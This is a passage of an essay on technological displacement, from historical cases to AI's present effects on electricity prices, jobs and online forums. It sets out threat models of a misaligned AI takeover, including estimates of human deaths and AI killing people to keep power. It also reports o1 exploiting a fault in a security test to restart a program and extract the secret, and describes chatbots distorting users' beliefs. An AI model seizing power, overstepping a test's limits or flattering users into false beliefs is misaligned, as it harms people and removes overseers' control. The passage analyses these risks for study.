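The average person has also gained a great deal. The historian James Riley (2005) estimates that life expectancy worldwide rose from about 29 years in 1800 to 67 in 2001. Average income has risen more than tenfold since 1820, according to the Maddison Project, which reconstructs historical national accounts. Labour-saving machines account for much of the rise in income. Life expectancy rose more directly because of clean water, vaccines and better medicine, which richer societies could pay for.

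These gains mostly went to people other than those displaced. A weaver who starved in 1830 got nothing from the wage growth of 1870, although his grandchildren benefited. The gap has not closed for the bison nations after 140 years, even though their members now live much longer than their ancestors did. An average can rise for two centuries while a small population is destroyed, because a few thousand people barely affect it.

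Selection also works in the opposite direction, because destroyed communities leave fewer records and the people who wrote about them were often those who had displaced them. Historians know of murnong largely from the diaries and memoirs of settlers and officials. Other peoples may have lost a staple food without anyone writing it down.

### Where the four conditions held

On the Great Plains and in Victoria, where the harm was worst, all four conditions for serious harm held: dependence, competition, no substitute or compensation, and no power to stop the process. This fits the account, but it is a weak test because the cases were chosen for their severity. A fair test would also need cases in which all four conditions held and little harm followed. Comparisons within each case are more useful.

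The steep losses in height on the plains appeared among peoples who had depended on bison as a main source of food. The Mandan lived in the middle of bison country but mainly farmed and traded for meat, so Feir and colleagues do not count them as a bison nation.

Native hunters, settlers and the robe trade had long drawn on the same bison herds. William Hornaday, a Smithsonian taxidermist who wrote the classic history of the slaughter, estimated that fewer than 500,000 bison were killed each year before 1870, which the herds could replace. Competition became dangerous when a new tanning method made every bison worth killing in any season. From then on, hide hunters were killing the animals that Native people hunted for food.

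The strongest evidence is that displaced people did better when they had a substitute for what they had lost, as was the case when wells failed in Karnataka. Access to credit narrowed the income gap among the bison nations, German manufacturing workers found other work, and American men fared better in states with stronger benefits. These consistent findings come from three countries and span more than a century.

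The effect of political power is harder to assess. The Plains nations had signed treaties that protected their hunting, but most of their members were not American citizens until 1924 and could not make the government honor the treaties. Aboriginal Victorians and handloom weavers had no effective vote either, so the nineteenth-century cases include no similar group with an effective vote for comparison. American factory workers could vote, and robots harmed them much less. But they also lived in one of the richest countries in the world, which may have protected them more than their votes did.

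### Why there is no case of everyone being displaced

If a technology had ever displaced all of humanity, nobody would be left to study it. Historians would therefore find no such case however great the danger had been, so the lack of one is less reassuring than it seems. The reasons past technologies displaced only some people are more informative.

All of these technologies still needed people. Tanneries needed hunters, sheep needed shepherds, and power looms needed mill hands to run them and customers to buy the cloth. Cars displaced walkers but needed drivers, and tractors replaced horses but needed farmers. Any of these technologies would have lost its workers and customers long before it ruined everyone.

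These displacements were also limited in space. Sheep eating the murnong in Victoria did not affect food in China, and people far away could send grain or take in survivors. This made little difference to an Aboriginal family in the 1840s, because the sheep had reached nearly all the land they knew, neighbouring peoples were losing their land too, and the outsiders with food to spare were the ones who had brought the sheep.

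Moravec assumes that machines will need no workers or customers and will spread everywhere. No historical case tests that assumption, but the worst cases come closest, because the people with the new technology did not need the people already living there.

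## How much it would cost to leave people enough

Settlers in Victoria could have kept their sheep off the best murnong grounds, but they would have given up valuable pasture. A machine economy might be so much larger than theirs that leaving people enough to live on would take only a tiny share of its resources. Some AI researchers therefore think many people could survive even if AI took control and cared very little about them. Others reply that the small size of that share is not in itself a reason for AI to leave it to people.

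### The energy people live on

A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts). They use much more energy for heating, transport and industry. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, which averages out at 19 terawatts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a slightly higher figure of 633 exajoules, or 20 terawatts. It also gives a figure of about 173,000 terawatts for the sunlight reaching the Earth, which reflects 30% and absorbs the rest.

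| | Terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food for eight billion people | 0.8 | 2 in 1,000 trillion |
| All the energy people now use | 20 | 5 in 100 trillion |
| Sunlight on the fields that could feed them | 1,500 | 4 in a trillion |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 120,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | all of it |

The figure for fields assumes 1,000 square metres per person. Crops turn less than a thousandth of the sunlight on a field into food that people eat. Factories that made food from electricity at 10% efficiency would need only 8 terawatts.

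The resources needed to spare people therefore depend on what they get to keep. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take a trillionth or less, though Greenblatt counts that as death for anyone who would object to it.

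### The argument that slight concern would be enough

In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that an AI would give up little by sparing people. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from speed, because industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Christiano thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by something like a month, which is about one part in 120 billion of the ten billion years it might spend spreading through other galaxies.

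Soares also mentions the energy stored in living things. All the plants and animals on Earth hold only about as much energy as the planet absorbs from the Sun in two days, so burning them would save very little time.

People often spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that on preserving wildlife or honouring gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like people's, so it might care slightly about the civilisation that built it.

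Carl Shulman made a related argument about the very long run. He imagined two civilisations spreading among the stars, one that wants only to spread and one that wants to create happy lives. The second can spread almost as fast if it waits to create those lives until it has settled the most distant galaxies it can reach. Its probes need extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth. After the first civilisation had travelled ten billion light years, the second would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

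Greenblatt suggests that an AI might also spare people because it could later meet aliens who cared about human survival and would reward it. He gives about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive of any kind to spare people, and about a 70% chance that it would have a sufficient one. After a takeover by misaligned AI, he expects about half of the people now alive to die and gives human extinction a 25% chance. He attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial growth and splits the rest about evenly between AI that kills people to win or keep power and AI that actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition.

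These numbers are guesses, and small disagreements about AI's motives change them a lot. One reader accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

### Yudkowsky's billionaire

In the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect AI to leave the Earth alone. He imagines AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that doesn't mean he will give it to you, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of AI and the sunlight.

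Having something Arnault wants would not be enough either. You could sell him a biscuit for $77 only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade their work for sunlight only if an AI could not use the same light to produce something it valued more than their work.

Yudkowsky concedes that an AI that wanted people to live could easily keep them alive, since 800 gigawatts would power every human body. He adds that the size of the solar system would then hardly matter. He and Christiano therefore agree that sparing people would take few resources, but disagree about whether an AI would want to.

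Yudkowsky expects it not to, partly because companies train AI to be persistent. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but it doesn't show that a persistent AI would try to capture unlimited sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that if one AI stopped at a few gigawatts, its developer or a rival would build a more ambitious one.

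Soares thinks making a very capable AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully. An AI that cared about something similar to people might also prefer to make its own version of them. He does not claim to be certain, however, and accepts that an AI might preserve records of people's brains and sell them to aliens.

Even an AI that cared about people might not spare them, because a small share of its resources can still be a large amount. Suppose it could settle a billion galaxies but had to give up one to spare people. If it values every galaxy equally, it will spare them only if it prefers that to whatever else it could do with the galaxy, no matter how many others it has. If each extra galaxy matters less to it than the last, as extra money usually does to a rich person, slight concern could be enough. Nobody knows which kind of preferences a very capable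 AI would have.

Equatorial Guinea's rulers, who had oil money but neglected the country's clinics, are a closer precedent than Arnault. Their example supports Yudkowsky's point that wealth alone does not make anyone generous, but they did not want to use up everything their people needed.

### How a race changes the price

Critch accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he expected the cost to matter much more in the early race between rivals.

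Suppose two AI-run industries are the same size, and one loses a month because it protects the climate. The damage to its position depends on how fast they are growing:

| Time for industry to double | The rival's lead after one month |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 6% |
| 9 days | about 10 times as large |

MIRI's scenario in which waste heat ruins the Earth within months implies a doubling time of nine days. At that rate, a month could decide who wins, though it would be trivial to an AI without rivals.

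Christiano largely agrees with Critch on this point. He considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover, because a few days' head start could give one system a much larger share of everything. Shulman's patient civilisation doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps up by postponing everything except growth, and people alive now need food in the meantime.

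If both industries accept the same delay, neither loses ground to the other, so with an agreement they could again spare people while giving up little. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement, as would the company boards in Critch's story.

An AI that ruled alone might still kill people to stop them from building a rival AI. Shulman replied that it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using little more energy than the person's body does. Christiano thinks a weaker AI might kill many people during a takeover because it had no safer way to win.

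### How much heat the Earth can take

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, but this heat hardly affects the global climate today. Balbi and Lingam calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) that it now adds about 0.04 watts to each square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

If energy use grew to 60 times its present level, it would reach 1,200 terawatts, or about 2.4 watts per square metre across the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. The carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere has a similar heating effect. Its concentration has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 425.6, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026). A standard formula, 5.35 × ln(425.6/280), gives 2.2 watts per square metre.

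The time this takes is ln(60)/ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate. It is about 180 years at 2.3% growth and about 16 years at 30%. The table extends the calculation to higher levels of energy use, with warming calculated using Balbi and Lingam's formula.

| Energy use compared with today | Added heat, watts per square metre | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
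| 60 times | 2.4 | 0.7 °C | 180 | 16 |
| 520 times | 20 | 6 °C | 275 | 24 |
| 1,080 times | 42 | 12 °C | 307 | 27 |
| 4,400 times | 172 | 42 °C | 369 | 32 |

Some ecological models suggest that rapid warming of 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for people and other placental mammals. At 42 °C, the planet could begin to lose its oceans to space. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, so real temperatures would probably be higher and reach these limits sooner.

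People could probably survive the first level, and waste heat, unlike carbon dioxide, stops when the machines stop. But at 30% growth, a problem the size of today's would take only 11 years to become one that could kill billions.

World energy use has so far grown far more slowly than 30% a year. It grew by an average of 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, and by 1.7% in 2025. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 15% a year would heat the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They chose 15% because AI's electricity demand has recently grown that fast, but AI is a small part of world energy use, and small industries often grow quickly for a while. Total energy use could probably grow at such rates only if machines built most of the new machines and power stations.

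These figures are for energy from sources such as nuclear reactors, which add heat that would otherwise not have been released. Solar panels use sunlight that was already arriving, so they warm the planet mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam find that, in the ideal case, solar panels add only about 30% as much heat as those other sources for the same power. Real panels are much less efficient, so their advantage is smaller and may disappear over bright desert.

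To supply 1,200 terawatts at 10 watts per square metre, solar farms would need 120 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of all the land on Earth. An economy using that much power would threaten people with its heat if it ran on reactors, or by taking farmland if it ran on solar farms.

### Moving industry into space

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, but machines might still compete with people for the little that does. Industry would start on Earth, where the mines, factories, power grids and cooling water already are. A company adding a reactor would compare the cost of building it on Earth with the cost of building it in orbit, and it would pay nothing for warming the air unless a government charged it. People could die while Earth was still the cheaper place to build. Christiano thinks this kind of industrial damage is a more plausible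 danger than collectors around the Sun.

*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) also treats heat as the nearest physical limit on AI's growth and proposes moving energy-intensive production off the planet. The machines that use the energy would have to move along with the equipment that collects it, because energy beamed down by satellites for use on the Earth would warm the planet just as reactors do.

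Data centres are good candidates for moving to space because they can send their output back by radio. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from such a move.

How long a cap on energy use would delay industry depends heavily on when companies start building in space. Suppose governments cap energy use on the Earth at 60 times today's level, and industry reaches the cap while growing at 30% a year. To keep growing at that rate, it would have to add 360 terawatts in space during the next year, which is 18 times everything humanity uses now. If companies had already built factories in space, the cap might delay them little. If they hadn't, it could delay them for years, far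 longer than the month Christiano estimates.

Once heavy industry had left, people could keep their farmland, water and climate, but they would still need an income or a legal right to use them. Much later, they might also need the gap that Yudkowsky describes in the solar collectors, to let sunlight reach Earth. Energy use would match the Sun's whole output in about 117 years if it grew 30% a year from today's level, or in about 1,340 years if it grew 2.3% a year.

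### Motive, speed and location

The low cost of leaving people enough protects them best when whoever controls industry, whether a government or an AI, wants them to live and has no dangerous rival. Even slight concern for people might then be enough, although an AI that cared very little might keep them alive in a shelter instead of keeping the Earth habitable. Governments and companies run by people have a much stronger motive to keep it habitable, since their leaders need to breathe the same air.

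When there are rivals, the outcome depends on how fast industry grows. If it doubles every 20 years, a country can spend a month protecting the climate without falling far behind. If it doubles every few days, even an AI that cares about people may not risk that delay unless its rivals wait too.

Sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. But that does not protect people from an AI that is completely indifferent to them and that nobody can force to give up those resources. If such an AI moved its industry into space, that would only postpone the danger until it wanted the Earth's materials or the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

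## What AI is displacing so far

AI still uses little of the world's energy. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That is roughly 0.25% of all the energy people use, and much of that electricity went to video, storage and ordinary websites. But data centres cluster in a few regions, and in parts of the United States they have already raised other people's electricity bills.

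### Who pays for the electricity

PJM Interconnection runs a power grid that serves 66 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year, a service called capacity. PJM pays every winning plant in an area the same price, so extra demand raises what customers pay for old plants as well as new ones.

The price of capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* by Sherman (2026) of the Citizens Utility Board, which represents Illinois consumers. Customers of the state's two big utilities now pay 29 to 50% more for their electricity supply than two years ago, so a family whose supply charge was $50 a month pays $65 to $75. Sherman blames capacity prices for most of the increase. Capacity now makes up about a fifth of the supply charge,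 so the elevenfold rise in its price would have raised the whole charge by about 22%, which is most of the 29% increase but less than half of the 50% increase.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, as Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. If residents paid all of that share, it would come to at most about $120 per person per year, but businesses and the data centres themselves pay part of it.

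Other figures make the role of data centres look smaller. They accounted for 9% of PJM's total wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). That share is about $5 billion, whereas total costs had risen by about $18 billion, or 46%, to $56.7 billion. Most of the increase must therefore have other causes, unless data centres also raised prices in ways that the 9% does not include.

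One rival explanation is poor planning. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost its residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the power industry. Both explanations can be true, because a badly designed auction makes a rush of new customers more expensive for everyone else.

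Customers are also paying for unbuilt data centres, because the auctions depend on demand forecasts. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centres out of the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

People can produce more electricity, unlike groundwater, and high prices should encourage companies to build power stations, but so far they haven't built them fast enough. Prices in the July 2026 auction hit the cap and the shortfall in reserves still grew, according to *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026). This is the kind of resource displacement Moravec described, but on a far smaller scale. In the invented hectare example, robots raised the rent fortyfold and people could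 no longer afford to eat. In Illinois, a household has $15 to $25 less a month to spend on other things, which matters most to people who already struggle to heat their homes.

### Memory chips, water and land

AI also competes with phones and laptops for memory chips. The memory that AI processors need takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as the ordinary kind, and the same few companies make both. One of them, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers, citing demand from AI data centres. Early in 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in a single quarter.

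The link to AI is unusually clear here because a manufacturer gave AI as the reason for its decision. But memory has always gone through booms and slumps, and the manufacturers had cut production after a glut in 2023, which left them less able to meet demand when it returned. Buyers of cheap phones and computers probably feel the increase most, since memory makes up a larger share of the price. New factories should ease the shortage, but they take years to build.

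Data centres use water for cooling. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, less than half a day's supply from the country's public water systems. Generating their electricity used roughly twelve times as much. Data centres' share of a local water supply can be much larger. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. That makes other users vulnerable in a drought, but it doesn't show that anyone went without water.

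Land is even less of a constraint. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Generating all of it from solar farms, at 10 watts per square metre, would have taken about 2,000 square kilometres, a little more than a thousandth of American cropland. Sherman reports that data centres' electricity use has more than doubled in four years. It would have to double about nine times from its 2023 level before the solar farms took up most of that cropland.

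### Websites and discussion forums

Websites that answer questions rely on visitors for subscriptions, advertising income, donations or volunteers. When AI answers the question first, fewer people visit. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that have a short answer, and people might not have clicked on a result for those anyway.

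Google search sent a third fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites in the year to November 2025, according to data cited in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* (Newman, 2026). The American presidential election in November 2024 must have inflated the fall somewhat. Wikipedia's loss was smaller. *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (Miller, 2025) reported that people viewed about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. Miller attributed this partly to AI answers and partly to younger people looking for information on video sites.

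The most convincing evidence concerns Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. The site's earlier decline alone would not explain why it suddenly fell behind the comparison sites. By the end of 2025 its users were asking fewer than 10,000 questions a month, down from more than 200,000 at its peak.

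A programmer who gets an instant answer from AI is usually better off, but the answer stays in a private conversation, where other people can't find it as they could on Stack Overflow. If the forum empties, a programmer who would rather not use AI has nowhere else to ask, much like the households in the invented town that still walked to the shop when it closed. AI companies would also lose a source of training data, since they trained their models on such forums.

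Hobbyists have had a similar experience. Volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the source code of old video games from the finished programs, and decomp.dev was one of the sites where they followed each other's progress. AI turned out to be very good at this work because a program can automatically check whether the rebuilt game matches the original. On October 15, 2026, the site announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work (404 Media, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). This is a pure case of niche displacement, since nobody stopped the volunteers from continuing by hand. They lost a pastime and some company but no income, and people who wanted to play or study the games got the code sooner.

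### Young people in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence about jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers, and sorts occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

The same three economists updated the results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap. The gap arose mostly because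 employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

Some of the evidence suggests that AI is a cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist them. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations does not remove the gap, which kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the trends began before many people used AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call the results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

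Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in government data and in two recessions that happened long before such AI existed. They sorted industries by exposure to today's AI and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44:

| Change in employment | Young, exposed | Young, other | Older, exposed | Older, other | Relative loss for the young |
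|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −10% | +6% | −7% | −6% | 15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −23% | −9% | −7% | −10% | 18% |
| 2022 to 2025 | −13% | +9% | +2% | +7% | 16% |

The last column shows how far young people's employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in other jobs, minus the same difference for older workers. This gap was about as large in both recessions as it has been recently, perhaps because firms trying to save money on office staff stop hiring beginners first. The recent fall could therefore have a cause other than AI.

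There was no recession between 2022 and 2025, though, and a gap this large was unusual in years without one. Older workers in exposed industries also did not lose ground this time. But when Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, they got a gap at least as large about 12% of the time, so something that affected whole sectors, such as finance or information, might explain much of the gap.

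A separate national survey, which runs to September 2026, gives a gap of about 12%. When every combination of occupation and state counts equally, the gap shrinks to 2%, which could easily be chance. The number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%. By that measure, young people missed out on job growth rather than losing jobs they already had.

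Studies that observe who uses AI are a more direct test. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Up to December 2024, chatbots had no measurable effect on users' earnings or hours, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. Jobs for young people had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but firms that adopted AI did not account for the decline. This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots, but weak evidence about the AI agents that arrived later, which can finish a day's work by themselves.

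Other studies differ even on whether employment and hiring rise or fall with AI. A note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis in which employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI. It also cites a study by Tucker in which the hiring of young people fell, although part of that fall may have begun before ChatGPT. Meng and Chen cite research that links AI adoption to slower junior hiring within firms, and other research in which firms that adopted an AI coding assistant hired more beginners in software.

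Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Graduates in computer science and related fields may still be having a very hard time. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data suggesting that their prospects are like those of people who graduate in a major recession. Both findings can be right, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

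AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, given the timing and the pattern across tasks. How much of the 19% it explains is unknown, but the Danish results and the earlier recessions suggest it may be well under half.

### Office jobs, computing degrees and workers' share of income

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

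The 1.5 million figure is the difference between the actual number of jobs and the number there would have been if the past trend had continued. It doesn't count people who lost their jobs, and it depends on how long that growth would have lasted. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any company had reorganised its work around AI. Something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

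Output in these sectors has kept growing. They produce more than 40% of American GDP with about 20% of the country's workers, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Before the pandemic they added an average of 569,000 jobs a year. AI would let firms produce more with fewer people, but the same pattern also appears when firms trim staff they hired too quickly.

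Students seem to expect AI to take computing jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, computing programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Fear of AI is a likely reason, but layoffs at technology companies would also put students off, and graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, who need visas. Handloom weaving shrank similarly when young people stopped entering the trade. Students today can choose another subject before spending years on computing, which should make the loss smaller.

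Workers' share of the whole economy has also reached a record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). Tabarrok's explanation for earlier declines was that the figures left out benefits. It doesn't explain this decline, because these figures include them.

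But the share was above 55% in 2000, so most of the fall happened before generative AI. AI could also lower the share without replacing anyone, because chip makers earn enormous profits from it and gross income includes what companies spend replacing chips that quickly become obsolete. Total pay can keep rising while its share of income falls.

### When people let AI decide

AI can also take over a person's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* examines this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of its four researchers work at Anthropic, and the company's models screened and rated the conversations. The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their values.

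A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm, which it divides into three kinds. AI might confirm a user's delusion that her neighbours are spying on her, judge whether a user is a good person, or write every message a user sends to his girlfriend. Severe potential for the first kind, distorting a user's view of reality, was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

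The study also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a conspiracy theory or regretted sending a message that AI had written. It found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice rarely go back and tell the chatbot. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 involving distorted beliefs.

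The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have held the same beliefs anyway, or taken equally bad advice from a friend or a website. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can mean rating a "moderate" case "severe".

Two other findings are more worrying than the rates. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common in the conversations that users rated, although this may be because different people were leaving ratings. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average. A company that trained AI to please its users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to, and competition would discourage it from stopping.

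### How close this is to serious harm

The effects most clearly linked to AI, such as higher computer memory prices and less active online forums, are mostly mild. It is much harder to attribute to AI the losses that could ruin someone's prospects, especially not being able to find a first job.

The scale is also still small. White-collar employment has fallen by about 2% from its level in April 2023, whereas more than 80% of Britain's handloom cotton weaving jobs disappeared between the 1820s and 1850. People who cannot get an office job have had other work available, because employment elsewhere has grown by several times as much, though some of those jobs pay less and make no use of an expensive degree. The present losses are therefore more like those of the telephone operators than those of the weavers.

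American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of past earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim it. The people who seem most exposed to AI are therefore among those it protects least. Irwin and Brown cite Gene Sperling, an adviser to three presidents, who wants to use the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments.

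None of these studies shows that AI has deprived a population of food, water or homes. At most, some individuals have lost their livelihoods, which is the mildest grade of serious harm. But deaths would be slow to appear in the data. The study that linked industrial robots to deaths in middle age came out more than a decade after factories installed the robots.

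## Whether people would notice and stop it

Harm that takes a decade to appear in the data may be hard to reverse by the time anyone measures it. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would react to AI long before that. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues, among others, describe a society sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition.

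Jedlička's main objection is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that speeds a change up, as when a firm that automates grows richer and lobbies for laws that let it automate more. He says they leave out feedback that slows a change down, as when people who lose their jobs elect a government that restricts AI. They also leave out conflict, organised protest and people's ability to choose, though he points out that new machines have repeatedly provoked revolts and political movements.

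People react to what they believe, whether or not it is true. A false rumour can ruin a bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and layoffs that the public blames on AI can cause protests even if bad management was the real reason. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than earlier generations. People whose income depends on AI would probably organise to defend it, so Jedlička expects conflict rather than united resistance. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to AI's expected arrival become strong enough to redirect its development. People who believe a prediction of disempowerment could then prevent it from coming true.

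The historical evidence for Jedlička's view is mixed. The crowds that smashed power looms in Lancashire in 1826 did not stop the looms from spreading. Farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success, and Hobsbawm and Rudé (1969) concluded in *Captain Swing* that the machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that societies may have escaped earlier dangers partly by luck. He does not work out how strong resistance to AI would have to be to succeed.

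Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider resistance. They expect AI surveillance to help governments break up protests before they grow, but think people can still intervene. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would act early enough and with enough power.

### Why people might react too late

Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, argue that each step towards relying on AI benefits whoever takes it, and that those who refuse fall behind. A hospital that lets AI plan its nurses' shifts saves money this year, while any loss of human control comes later and affects everyone. Restrictions on AI are also hard to enforce, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more money it costs them.

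Workers may also lose their bargaining power before they see a reason to use it. Suppose a strike by an insurer's claims handlers costs the company $5 million a week. Once AI can handle 80% of the claims, a strike costs $1 million a week, and once AI can handle all of them, a strike costs nothing. The handlers could have won the best contract before the AI worked well, when few of them were worried about it. Automation does not weaken votes in this way, so people could still act through elections after strikes had stopped working.

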